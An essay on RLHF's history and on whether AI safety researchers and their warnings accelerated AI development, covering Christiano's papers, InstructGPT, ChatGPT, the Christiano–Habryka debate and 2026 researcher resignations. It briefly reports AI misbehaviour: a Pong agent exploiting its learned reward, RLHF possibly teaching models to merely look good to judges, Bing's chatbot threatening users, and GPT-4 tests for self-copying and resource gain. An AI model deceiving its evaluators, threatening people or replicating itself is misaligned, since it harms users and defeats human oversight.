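Most of the argument is about RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in explaining the problem it addressed. Nobody knows how to write a reward for scrambling an egg, and a rough attempt may produce something like the boat that went in circles. But a person can often recognise good behaviour without being able to describe or demonstrate it.

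People compared pairs of clips of a program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A second program, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to score each moment so that the preferred clips got higher totals. As the first program trained to earn high scores, people judged clips of its new behaviour.

The reward model turns its scores into a prediction of which clip a person will choose:

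P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Here R_A is the total score for clip A, R_B is the total for clip B, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The predicted chance that a person picks A depends only on the gap between the totals. It is 50 per cent if they are equal, 73 per cent if A is ahead by 1, and 88 per cent if A is ahead by 2. When a person picks the clip with the lower predicted chance, training adjusts the scores to raise that chance. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the 73 per cent to 71.

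| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Atari games | 5,500 per game | As good or better on some games, worse on others |
| A backflip by a one-legged simulated robot | 900 | The robot flipped, landed upright and repeated it |

Teaching the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, without anyone writing a reward function for it. Contractors typically needed three to five seconds per comparison, and they judged less than 1 per cent of what the programs did. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, and the computing cost about $25.

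The main advance was that the method needed little human feedback. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their basic approach was the same as in work from 2012, which had used much simpler tasks. They also found that the reward model could capture only part of what people wanted. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on forever.

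### From backflips to ChatGPT

Christiano tried the method on a language model in 2017, but the results were not good enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018, and its first paper on language models came out the next year. Its lead author, Daniel Ziegler, was one of the recruits who had left a doctorate for this work.

OpenAI's alignment team then applied the method to GPT-3, a large model that had learned to predict the next word of web pages and often failed to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

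1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The language model trained to earn high scores from the reward model.

They called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about 25 per cent less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but it did no better on tests of bias.

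These results support both sides of the argument, because the training that made the model more truthful also made it a much better product. A company could now please its customers with a model less than a hundredth of the size. But the small model was not more capable in general, and Ouyang and colleagues found that their training could make a model worse at some standard language tests. They also warned that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and themselves.

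ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) wrote that it trained ChatGPT on conversations with the same methods as InstructGPT, starting from a model that had finished its main training early that year. By January 2023, ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users, according to the bank UBS. Microsoft and Google were by then racing to release their own chatbots.

### Christiano's defence

That same month, Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his part in this. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to judge what a system does and train it on their judgements. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought this would take too much human time to be practical, so they had little interest in his worry about what to do when people can't tell whether an action is good.

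Christiano wanted a basic version so that researchers could study how it fails and improve it. One proposed improvement is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides who is right. It needs much of the same machinery as RLHF. He also thought it was easier to interest other researchers in a failure they could see than in one somebody had predicted.

Paul Christiano didn't think his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had sped AI up much. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. He guessed that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not the top 10. He guessed that it had sped AI up by a few tenths of a per cent over that period, or perhaps a few days.

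Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment, and credited RLHF with at least half of that. Christiano replied that $10 billion was only 2 to 5 per cent of Habryka's own figure for total investment in AI that year. He thought ChatGPT impressed people mainly because OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation and made it easy to try, and because they hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

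They tried to settle this by comparing models. OpenAI had released two versions of its model, the earlier one trained without reinforcement learning and the later one with it, and Christiano thought the difference was modest. But OpenAI seems to have trained the earlier version on answers that human reviewers had rated highly, so it had already benefited from human feedback. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had insulted and threatened users, as an example of a model without RLHF. That was weak evidence too, because it relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and other readers thought Microsoft had just trained it badly.

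### How soon others would have done it

One reader argued to Christiano that his work had either made no difference, because other people would soon have invented RLHF anyway, or had sped up dangerous AI. Christiano answered that most of science consists of doing things sooner than somebody else would have, and that you have to weigh the harm against the benefit. This is a good answer, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If he claims the benefit of having RLHF several years early, he can't also say that the commercial effects would have happened at the same time without him.

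Habryka noted that no company focused on making AI more capable had set up its own RLHF system, except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. DeepMind had used RLHF in Sparrow, a chatbot it described in September 2022, but one of the project's leaders, Irving, had moved there from OpenAI. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done the same or something equally good without any earlier safety work. Habryka replied that Schulman was partly motivated by safety.

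Safety researchers therefore probably brought RLHF forward, perhaps by a year or more. It is less clear that they brought forward chatbots in general. By early 2022 Google had a capable conversational model, LaMDA, which it had trained without RLHF and not released to the public.

Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of the time lost are closer than you would expect from their argument. Christiano thought OpenAI's release of ChatGPT brought general AI 1 to 4 weeks closer, while Habryka thought it was 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates were guesses, and neither man had a testable model of AI progress.

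Christiano also argued that losing a week didn't matter much, because so little work on AI risk was being done each week in 2018. But speeding up AI in 2018 removes a week just before dangerous systems arrive, when far more people are working on the problem. Christiano himself expects most of the useful safety work to happen then. With about 1,100 people in the field, as in 2025, losing a week means losing about 21 years of one person's work, and losing 16 weeks means losing about 340 years.

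ChatGPT also drew people into the field. About 440 of those 1,100 posts were at organisations founded in 2023 or later. If none of these posts would have existed without ChatGPT, one year of work in them would make up for even Habryka's highest estimate. The effect on recruitment could therefore be as large as the lost time, although many of the posts would surely have existed eventually, and a large safety field is no use if governments run out of time to act on its findings.

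Two of Christiano's concessions are more damaging than most of the objections. He had hoped to move quickly from RLHF to debate and similar methods, but those methods didn't work well until models were about 100 times larger than he had expected. He admitted that researchers could have worked on other things until someone else developed RLHF. He also thought the better case for harm was that people worried about safety had helped train large language models in the first place.

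GPT-3 is the obvious example. Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, was the lead author of the GPT-3 paper in 2020, and Dario Amodei was its senior author. Both later co-founded Anthropic. GPT-3 showed the industry how much a language model could gain from size alone, which probably did more to start the race than RLHF did. But worried people didn't invent the main ingredients. Google researchers working on translation designed the transformer, the type of network GPT-3 uses. Christiano notes that Alec Radford's early work at OpenAI on generative pre-training, in which such a network first learns to predict text, had nothing to do with alignment.

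*RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* adds that RLHF hides misalignment, because people reward what looks good to them and a model may learn to look good. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that the method gives them realistic cases of a system misleading the people who judge it. His reply is convincing as it applies to researchers, but it doesn't address the customer who sees a polite chatbot and assumes that someone has solved the problem.

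### What the founders have said

The other half of the charge is that the warnings themselves caused people to found and fund AI companies. Sam Altman said nearly the same thing in February 2023, when he tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate general AI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

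The claim about DeepMind has some support. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference, and he became their first major backer. Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk also invested. Musk later said he invested to track how fast AI was improving, not to make money. He has also said he helped start OpenAI because he thought Larry Page, whose company had bought DeepMind, did not care enough about the danger.

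Altman's tweet is weak evidence about his motives. He wrote it seven years after OpenAI began, to tease a man who was warning that AI companies would get everyone killed. An email he sent to Musk in May 2015, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit, is better evidence because it dates from the time of the decision. Altman wrote that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. But he wanted help from Musk, who was rich and known to be worried about Google.

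Benjamin Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, also cited safety, saying that the founders left OpenAI because they felt it was not the priority when it counted, according to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026). That may explain why they changed companies, but they were already building large models at OpenAI.

Founders have good reasons to say they built something out of concern for humanity. It sounds better than saying they wanted to be rich or first, and it appeals to employees who share the concern. The founders also can't know what they would have done without the warnings. Google was investing heavily in deep learning before OpenAI existed, so large AI projects would have existed anyway. The warnings more plausibly added competitors, and competition gives companies less time to be careful.

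In 2022 Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, invested about $500 million in the AI company Anthropic. Bankman-Fried had gone into finance to earn money for effective altruist causes. The investment was more than 50 times what Farquhar had expected the whole AI safety field to spend in 2017.

### "Gambling with our lives"

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026, saying that the company and OpenAI were both racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, according to Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn’t the Only One* (2026). At 27, he was too young to have been among the readers who changed careers in 2017.

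Coxon's career is a small example of what the critics describe, since a reputation for safety attracted a researcher whose job was to make models more capable. It doesn't show that this sped up AI, because he had been doing the same work at OpenAI.

According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure to compete. He did not call it fake. In a long version of his posts, printed by the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the danger. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

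He called this an arrogant gamble that a private company should not take on everyone's behalf. He argued that anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry should be extraordinarily confident that no safer course is available. He also wrote, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, that executives who sound measured in the press admit in private to being afraid, a claim outsiders can't check.

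Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The Next Web reported this as an admission that the company was not on a path to a solution, which is a stronger claim than he made.

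Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement, and he gave no calculation for it. Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent not unreasonable but added that nobody knows how to estimate such a number, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026).

In 2023, Christiano thought his work had sped up AI by a few days. Semafor has since reported that he sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If he is right, those few days matter more now. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention two days before Coxon resigned, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. Employees also published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

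El Observador lists Coxon as the twelfth in a series of public departures that began with Anthropic's founders. The list includes Carroll Wainwright, a primary author of the InstructGPT paper, who left OpenAI in May 2024 after losing confidence in the company's commitment to its mission. But the people on the list had different complaints. Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Because the list covers only public departures, it also leaves out people who were equally worried but stayed, or who left without saying why.

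### Whether they made the companies more careful

There is some evidence that worried people inside AI companies have made them more careful. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before release. During that time it let Christiano's Alignment Research Center check whether the model could copy itself and gain resources. Companies with no interest in extinction risk probably would not have tested for self-copying in 2022. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to how dangerous its models were, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar ones. But the policies are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own, as Anthropic has done more than once.

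Anthropic also had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, so the delay probably gained the world very little time. Google had been holding back LaMDA as well, although it was not founded out of fear of AI. A large company may be cautious for ordinary reasons, such as protecting its reputation, and Google was more cautious than OpenAI in this case.

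Worried employees may have had more effect by speaking in public. Yudkowsky had been giving much the same warning for years with little success. The Los Angeles Times reported that Coxon's post received more than 150 million views, that Senator Bernie Sanders was demanding a ban on superintelligent AI, and that Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican in the House, wanted a special session of Congress on the subject. The view count doesn't show how many people read the post, and neither demand had become law. But politicians who had ignored philosophers seem to have listened to Coxon, who had built the models himself.

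Coxon was fairly hopeful that American AI companies could agree to slow down together, and thought the attack on Hugging Face had made this more feasible. He was much less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.
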